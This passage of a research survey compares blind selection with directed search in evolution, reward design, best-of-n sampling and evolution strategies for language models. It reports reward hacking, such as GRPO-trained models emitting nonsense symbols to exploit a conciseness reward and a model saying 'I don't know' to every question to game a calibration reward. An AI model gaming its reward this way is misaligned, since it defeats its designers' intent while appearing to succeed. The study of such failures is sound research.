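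We can compare the size of these effects in Samuelson and Swinkels' example. If a directed search adjusted the appetite y by following the slope of the agent's chance of success, it would strengthen the appetite from y = 0, where the slope is 1/6, until y reached 1/3. Blind selection also moves y toward 1/3, because each small increase in y up to that point raises fitness too.

The main difference would be in precision. Near the peak, an appetite that is wrong by d lowers fitness by about 0.32d². With an Nₑ of 10,000, this loss is below the drift limit when d is less than about 0.013. A blind search would therefore leave the appetite uncertain by about 4% of its value, but the agent has the appetite in the first place because of its own ignorance.

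This calculation covers a single motive with a single peak, and the two searches could reach different results with more complicated motives. We can't check this against natural history, because no directed search has ever worked on the same genomes under the same conditions. No comparison we can make there holds either the number of evaluations or the fitness reached equal. Computer experiments that evolve reward functions can at least control those quantities.

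The other difference is speed. A mutation that gave people 10% more children would take roughly 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, to spread through a population of 10,000. Modern contraception has existed for only a few generations. A faster search could have responded to it by now, but only after it had begun to affect reproduction. Before contraception existed, the desire for sex and the desire for children led to much the same number of descendants, so a faster search for fitness would have done little to favor one over the other.

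## Simulated evolution of reward functions

In a computer simulation, unlike in natural history, researchers can choose the measure of fitness, rerun evolution as often as they like and see where the motive that produces the most fitness differs from fitness itself. These experiments have two loops. The outer loop picks a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. In the inner loop, a new agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. At the end of the agent's life, the outer loop measures its fitness, such as the number of meals it ate, and compares reward functions by fitness alone.

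### Inherited evaluations

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of this kind in 1991. Their agents live in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses moves and learns from these ratings. If a move leads to a higher rating, the agent becomes more likely to make that move again in similar situations. Agents with enough energy reproduce and pass on mutated copies of what they inherited. Evolution therefore shapes the evaluation network only through which agents survive and reproduce.

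Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they reported no statistical tests and few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when the population died out or after 2,000 steps.

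| Agents | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning extended survival by about 6%. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may not come from better evaluations, because agents also inherited the starting weights of their action networks. Evolution without learning did slightly worse than random movement. About 12% of the populations with both evolution and learning were still alive at the cutoff, so longer trials might show a larger benefit.

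### When fitness is not the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized the outer loop as the problem of finding the reward function r that gives an agent the highest expected fitness.

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is its fitness. Researchers call the search for r* the optimal reward problem. One candidate is a reward that copies fitness, so the best reward can't do worse than that, but it may do better.

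In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid gains fitness by eating but not by drinking. It cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Food and water are in two corners, which vary between environments. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best of these assigned −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under some other rewards, agents spent less of their lives thirsty but ate too little.

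The best reward can be much further from fitness than this. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

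The bird counts what has followed each of its actions and uses these counts to plan as far ahead as it needs. Its weakness is that it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it cannot take into account which corridors it has just checked.

The outer search chose the two weights, a and b, in this reward:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

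The number c is how many steps ago the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is zero if the bird repeats an action at the next step, and 99% of b if it last took the action 100 steps ago.

With a = 1 and b = 0, the reward matches fitness, and the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms in its life, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random. The first bird's model predicts food where the bird has found it before, but the next worm is always somewhere else. The model also predicts that untried actions will change nothing, so planning gives the bird no reason to explore.

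The best reward had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, and with it the bird ate 408.7 worms. With this reward, an action unused for 100 steps earns 0.98, more than six times as much as eating. This proxy leads the bird to move through the corridors systematically. The small reward for eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would eat a worm only by chance.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested the same rewards over 200,000 steps and added an agent that tracks which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

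| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 60 |
| Poor memory, reward for eating only | 0.09 |
| Poor memory, best proxy reward | 745 |
| Good memory | 1,153 |

The proxy makes up for much of the missing memory. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human desires. Here the experimenters could measure the benefit while keeping the bird, its lifespan and the rules of its world the same. The bird plans to maximize its reward, so the reward is its goal in a fairly literal sense. The outer score counted worms correctly, but selection on that score produced a goal that is mostly about novelty.

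More attempts would not correct this. As in the numerical model, they favour whichever goal scores higher, which here is the proxy. A directed search that climbs toward higher fitness could find the proxy in fewer attempts, so better guidance would favour it too.

### Lifting the agent's limits

If a proxy is useful only because an agent is limited, it should lose its advantage as the agent improves. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird that could always see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth. At intermediate depths, the proxy helped considerably, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, and no reward did better than fitness itself.

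In that experiment, each bird had a reward chosen for its own ability. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) comes close to testing an agent that improves while keeping its old reward. Here the agent is limited by the length of its life. It lives on a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values each worm eaten at 0.04 and each fish at 1. To eat a fish, the agent must first carry a worm to the fish without eating it, which takes much longer to learn than eating worms.

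Sorg searched for the best reward for agents with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Agents needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so those with lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps had too little time left to benefit from it. For these lifetimes, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and strongly penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalized worms. Agents whose reward kept the designer's ranking benefited from fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

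Sorg also plotted the progress of two agents, one with the reward function that was best for 25,000 steps and the other with the one that was best for 26,000. The first soon settled into eating worms at a steady rate. The second earned little at first but overtook it by about step 26,000. If the first agent earns at its steady rate from the start and the second earns nothing until step 12,000, the second must then earn about 1.86 times as fast to catch up by step 26,000. The table extends this estimate, with the first agent's total at 26,000 steps set to 100.

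| Length of life in steps | Worm eater | Fish eater |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 77 | 57 |
| 26,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 192 | 271 |

At 20,000 steps, the reward that penalizes fish is the better choice. At 50,000, it gives the designer a score almost 30% lower than the other reward would. The designer's score is correct throughout, so this is a decoupling of the agent's goal. Trying more rewards with lifetimes of 25,000 steps would only make the search more certain to select the one that penalizes fish. The designer would have to score longer lifetimes to avoid the loss.

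### Changing the environment

A proxy can survive a change of environment if the limitation it compensates for still matters in the same way. Sorg and colleagues tested this in two worlds that their agent could not model correctly. One has a dark room in which two squares look identical to the agent, and the other has a fan that blows the agent away from the worm. In both, the best reward penalizes visits to places where the agent's predictions keep failing, so the agent takes a longer but more reliable route.

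Sorg and colleagues then tested each reward in the other world. In the dark-room world, the agent ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps with either reward, compared with 14 when only eating earned reward. In the windy world, it ate 81 with the reward chosen for that world, 78 with the one from the dark-room world, and 34 when only eating earned reward. They call this a small and preliminary test, and the two worlds had much in common.

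An outer search can also prepare an agent for a change during its life. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so agents practised opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. The outer search had scored whole lives that included this change, so the experiment did not test whether agents could handle an unforeseen one.

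Potential-based shaping adds rewards that provably leave the best long-run behaviour unchanged. Sorg explains that for many learning agents, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how valuable each situation is, which experience gradually replaces. Shaping can therefore speed up a slow learner without giving it a lasting proxy. It can't help the bird with the poor memory, which needs a permanent reason to keep exploring.

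### Exhaustive search and gradients

Testing every candidate reward function takes a lot of computation. For the boxes, Singh and colleagues tested each of 54,000 reward functions over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps. That comes to 108 billion steps, not counting repeats with different learning settings.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduces a directed search that improves the reward during a single agent's lifetime. At each step, the agent plans with its current reward and chooses an action, with some randomness. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each reward weight would have altered the probability of that action. When the designer's own reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recent actions that led to it more likely. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at a stable point, usually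 a local optimum, where any small change to the reward makes results worse. The search can get stuck there even if a better reward exists, whereas exhaustive search can find the best reward on its list.

Sorg and colleagues also tested the method on a bird that could see the worm but had to learn how its world works. Planning six steps ahead was enough to foresee every meal, and a bird that planned that far gained nothing from changing its reward. Birds that planned less far ahead improved a great deal. When the reward could take a separate value for every combination of observation and action, birds at all planning depths approached the best possible performance within about 5,000 steps. Each bird learned within a single life, but they also tuned the method's settings for each planning depth, which took many more lives.

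A directed search can also produce a reward that compensates for errors in the agent's model. In another test, the bird's fixed model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the bird eventually reached the best possible performance. Sorg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible reward can produce any behaviour that depends on the current observation, however bad the agent's model is. Such a reward might penalize a route that a wall blocks. If someone then removed the wall, the bird would keep avoiding the route until its reward adapted.

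Continued adaptation could therefore limit the harm from an outdated proxy, as long as the designer's reward is still available to correct it. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) applies a similar idea to simulated evolution. Its agents learn in a world where the behaviour needed for survival can change.

Sorg and colleagues compared their gradient method with fixed rewards and with a version that did no planning, but not with exhaustive search, so their results don't show whether gradient and exhaustive search find different proxies given equal computation or at equal fitness. None of these studies varied the number of rewards tried and measured how far the winning reward diverged from fitness.

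The worm-and-fish world would suit such an experiment. Researchers could choose the best of 10, 100 or 1,000 random rewards for a life of 25,000 steps, then let agents with each winning reward live for 50,000. A small search might select a reward that only mildly favours worms, so the agent could still start fishing later. A larger search would more often find a reward that penalizes fish heavily, and an agent with that reward could do worse in the longer life.

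## Picking the best of many answers against reinforcement learning

Experiments with language models vary the number of attempts and measure how far the highest score diverges from the quality it is meant to represent. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning can use the same imperfect score, so researchers can compare many undirected attempts with directed training.

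The comparison measures overoptimization of a score, not what goal an agent has. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), best-of-n does not modify the model, so drawing more answers leaves any goals the model has unchanged. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but these experiments measured only the quality of the answers.

### A reward model in place of people

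The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Pushing this score too high can make the answers worse, but measuring the decline takes a very large number of human judgements. In the foundational study of this decline, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

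Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

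One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect measure of quality too. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many questions.

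### What n draws cost in KL divergence

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized and original models. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so its result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It gives 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats for 60,000.

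The derivation starts by ranking every possible answer from 0 to 1 by its proxy score, so that a single draw is equally likely to land at any rank x. The best of n draws has the density n·xⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log x. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

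The formula assumes that no two answers tie, but it doesn't depend on how good the ranking is. For choosing the best of 1,000 answers by a fixed but meaningless ranking, the formula also gives 5.9 nats.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

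The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

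Under the best-of-n law, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning law, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The table applies the best-of-n law to a hypothetical proxy whose gold score peaks at 100 answers.

| Answers drawn | KL in nats | d | Gain, as a share of the peak |
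|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 56% |

The gain would not disappear until about 5 million answers.

Gao and colleagues also tested a language model with 6 billion parameters. It gained less from optimization than the smaller model because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

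### Comparing the two methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training can change a model's output in ways that don't affect the score, and these changes also add to the KL divergence. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

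The methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Under light optimization, reinforcement learning, the directed search, had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the quality of best-of-n. With further optimization, it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

This comparison matches the two methods on the score reached, but not on the number of evaluations or the compute. Best-of-n has to draw n answers to every new question, while reinforcement learning uses most of its compute once, during training. Gao and colleagues also used mostly default PPO settings on one kind of task, so the higher peak may not occur with other settings or tasks.

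Later work helps explain the difference in KL. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of answers. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same average proxy score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to reach that same optimum. Blind draws can therefore nearly match the ideal result of directed training, which suggests that the extra KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from how the training proceeded. Most of their runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had an effect like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence.

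The shape of the curve is weak evidence of which kind of search produced it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, and under loose KL limits it often peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well.

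Fresh feedback might delay the decline in the gold score. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. At the distance where the score would peak with a single reward model, using two stages would increase the gain by 69%. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances covered in each stage can be added together.

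### When more draws eventually hurt

In the normal-noise model, true value kept rising with the number of draws, so the fall in gold scores needs another explanation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome can depend on how common extreme errors are. They write the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and consider only answers that score above a threshold t. Best-of-n is similar because a larger n raises the score an answer needs to win.

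An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with true quality, then as t increases:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

In the limit, the selected answers are no better than unselected ones, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from one enormous error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, as normally distributed errors do, and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected answers instead grows without bound.

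Suppose, for example, that true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals true quality except for one answer in 1,000, where a glitch adds a huge amount that varies greatly between glitches. If any of the n answers has a glitch, the answer with the largest glitch wins, and its true quality averages 0.

| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one glitch | Average quality of the winner |
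|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A directed search could do better or worse in this example. If the score doesn't rise gradually toward a glitch, a search that takes small steps will usually miss it. But once reinforcement learning has sampled a glitch, it makes similar answers more likely. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with a KL divergence close to zero by giving extremely overrated answers on rare occasions. They do not show that training would find such a model.

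Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them and found score distributions consistent with light tails. Random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, so they also used a gradient-guided search to find strings that one of the models scored highly. These strings were so improbable that producing the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

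If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, gold scores should not have fallen as they did. More likely, the errors depend on the answer's content, and Kwa and colleagues agree that independence probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because they were better in its training data. Optimization can then make answers longer than the point at which this holds. A larger n then selects for the error itself, even if no single error is extreme.

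### How many draws are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + ε√n

C is larger when the model rarely produces the best answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's answers. More draws are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term. But they also make it more likely that the reward model overrates a bad answer, which increases the second. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error raises the best number of draws by about 59%. This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues prove that a harmful combination of model and reward model exists for any large n, but many combinations do much better.

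Their experiments show how much the reward model matters. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer questions from three tests and picked the best of 8,192 answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
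| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Picking the best of 8,192 answers did worse than taking a single answer only with the weakest reward model, and that model's result on MMLU is within the margin of error. *APLOT* (2025) repeated Gao and colleagues' test with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. An improved method of training the proxy kept the gold score rising as selection increased to 5 nats, which corresponds to picking from about 400 answers.

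Choosing less greedily can also prevent the decline. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain with the weakest reward model on school mathematics, but did no better than best-of-n with the two strongest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on the same test rose and then fell under best-of-n, but kept improving under a more cautious rule.

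The right amount of caution varies between questions. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) call a question heavy-tailed if many of its answers score close to the maximum, which is not how Kwa and colleagues use the term. Their theory favours caution for these questions, and picking the top answer when high scores are rare. Their estimates of tail heaviness varied widely across 500 questions, so they adjust the selection rule to each question. This avoided the decline that best-of-n showed as the number of answers rose to 1,024.

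Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find the best n, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The method relies on their theorem that, as n grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but they state it for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose a reward model overrates bad answers within its top 0.1%, but its top one in a million are good. Average true quality would then rise, fall and rise again as n grows, and a search for a single peak could stop at the wrong n.

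How good best-of-n is also depends on the measure of success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by how often its answers win pairwise comparisons, which is closer to how developers train reward models. By this measure, several of the more cautious alternatives are provably suboptimal. Best-of-n can still exploit errors in the reward model, but Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant that provably avoids this.

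Reinforcement learning also overoptimizes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), most of the existing training methods tested drove the true score down, while a method that penalizes outputs unfamiliar to the reward model kept it rising. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also depend on different properties of the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not necessarily for policy-gradient training, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

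### Robots with a shared critic

In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) worked with robots in simulated household tasks and trained critics, networks that estimate how likely an action is to lead to success. The robot's control model forms each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The experiment used the critic's estimates in three ways. Best-of-n draws several finished actions and takes the one the critic rates highest. Gradient guidance adjusts a single action as it forms, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The third method uses the critic to fine-tune the control model itself.

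The table shows success rates for two control models. The last four rows are averages over five visual conditions.

| Control model and task set | No critic | Best-of-n | Gradient guidance | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, Object | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| MolmoAct2, Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 84.6% | 59.6% |
| MolmoAct2, Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% |
| MolmoAct2, Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 58.4% |
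| MolmoAct2, long tasks | 65.8% | 0.2% | 67.8% | 53.2% |

Best-of-n slightly helped the smaller model, SmolVLA, but MolmoAct2's performance collapsed, even though every candidate action came from MolmoAct2 itself, which usually succeeded on its own. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to overoptimization, because the critic is reliable only for actions similar to those in its training data. A robot also chooses many actions in each task, so the critic has many chances to pick a bad one.

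The contrast with gradient guidance is striking, but the two methods did not optimize the critic's score equally hard. Kim and colleagues chose the guidance strength by its success on each set of tasks, so they could keep the guidance weak wherever stronger guidance did harm. Fine-tuning is also a directed search, and it made MolmoAct2 considerably worse. Kim and colleagues think fine-tuning a model of this size needs more than the matched training time they allowed. If so, the drop in performance may be due more to unstable training than to errors in the critic.

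## Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning in language models

Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, unlike best-of-n sampling. Researchers have trained the same language models with each method on the same rewards. They have compared how the two methods handle a flawed reward and how they affect unrewarded abilities, but not which goals the models learn.

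### How random noise becomes a direction

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version of the algorithm to fine-tune every weight in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each step has five parts:

1. Draw N sets of noise, ε₁ to ε_N. Each set contains one normally distributed random number for every weight.
2. Make N copies of the model and add a different set of noise to each, multiplied by a small number σ.
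3. Score each copy on the training questions. The copies always choose the most likely next token, so any difference in reward comes from their weights.
4. Subtract the average reward from each copy's reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result, Z, is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the others.
5. Discard the copies and move the original weights, θ, by the average of the noise weighted by Z:

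θ_new = θ_old + α · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step.

To see why this works, suppose the model does better when one weight is larger. Copies whose noise raised that weight tend to have a positive Z, so they push it up. Copies whose noise lowered it tend to have a negative Z, and multiplying that by the negative noise also pushes the weight up. If the weight doesn't affect the reward, the pushes go in both directions and mostly cancel.

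Each copy is a blind attempt, but the step that combines them has a direction. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, describe what the algorithm climbs:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

F is the reward of a single model, and F_σ is the average reward of its noisy copies. Averaged over many draws, the reward-weighted noise points in the direction that increases F_σ fastest. Evolution strategies therefore estimate the gradient of F_σ, not of F, without computing a gradient directly.

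The estimate is very rough. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculate how much of a step's squared length follows the slope when the reward rises linearly:

share = (1 + (N + 1)s) / (d + (N + 1)s)

Here d is the number of weights, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the variation in reward among the copies comes from the slope. With 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the share is at most about eight billionths. Training still works because the useful parts of successive steps add up, while the random parts mostly move the weights in directions that don't affect the reward.

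GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in most of these comparisons, also standardizes rewards within a group. But its group consists of several answers from one model to the same question, and the answers vary because the model samples each token at random. Like other policy-gradient methods, GRPO computes its weight changes with a backward pass.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights, using a population of 30 copies. Earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, their method beat every reinforcement learning variant they tried on all seven models, although they tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model. With one 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 60.5% accuracy, against 43.8% for the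 best alternative.

That lead may depend on the implementation. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same algorithm with a different implementation of GRPO, using the same batch size and number of sampled answers. GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by a few percentage points.

Gan and Isola found that helpful random changes are common around large pretrained models, which may explain why so few copies suffice. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that using fewer copies hurt a larger model less. After 300 steps, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. With eight copies, the smallest model's reward fell from 0.478 at step 100 to 0.442 at step 300, apparently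 because the harm from random movement outweighed the gain from following the estimated slope.

Many random changes that raise a model's score do so by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers scored 300 random changes to each of 18 models on school mathematics problems and kept the best 20 for each model. On average, 20% of the kept changes also improved results on new problems, and for six models none did. A lucky score has less influence in evolution strategies because each step averages over all the copies and the next step draws new noise.

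### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues tested the two methods on a reward that is easy to exploit. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers, running each setting four times for 1,000 steps. GRPO can include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs move away from the original model's. When the penalty was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The model trained with evolution strategies never did this, though it was trained without a penalty.

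The table gives averages and standard deviations across runs. Qiu and colleagues left the models that exploited the reward out of these figures.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, penalty 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
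| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

The two methods reached roughly equal reward but differed in the quality of their answers. Evolution strategies gave more consistent results and stayed closer to the original model. However, the first two rows are each averages over fewer than four runs, because they exclude failed runs. The experiment is also small. Eight runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 31% per run.

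Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that evolution strategies raise the average reward of a group of models with similar weights, and a model that exploits the reward seldom has neighbours that also score well. The second is that GRPO samples every token, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns an undeserved reward. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being such a symbol, about 1% of 100-token answers would contain one, and training would then make it more common. Evolution strategies add noise to the weights instead, so a noisy copy of the model produces the symbol only if the change in its weights makes that symbol the most likely choice.

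The researchers did not test either explanation directly, which they could have done by adding noise to the weights of the models that produced nonsense and measuring how quickly the reward fell. They cite work from 2018 in which evolution strategies made a network of about 167,000 weights more robust to such noise, but a more robust network is not necessarily less likely to learn to exploit its reward. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in 2025, they suggest that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, but acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence.

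### An exploit that survives the noise

A later experiment from the same laboratory shows that evolution strategies can also exploit a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. In one version, the model earned reward whenever its claim to know or not know an answer matched whether it answered correctly. It learned to respond "I don't know" to every trivia question. A model that does this earns full reward with almost no correct answers, provided it also says that it doesn't know the answers when asked separately.

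A lower learning rate prevented the complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. When Park and colleagues added a reward for correct answers, accuracy recovered to 41.9%, and the model's claims matched its performance slightly more often than before. As in the conciseness experiment, the fault was in the reward, so this is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization.

The result is compatible with the idea that neighbours matter. Small random changes probably don't disrupt a simple behaviour like giving the same response to everything, but they may disrupt a particular string of nonsense symbols. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1.0, but only 20% of noisy copies keep it and the rest earn 0.3. The copies average 0.44, well below an honest solution whose copies average 0.88. If 95% of the copies keep the exploit, their average rises to 0.965, which is higher than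 the honest solution's.

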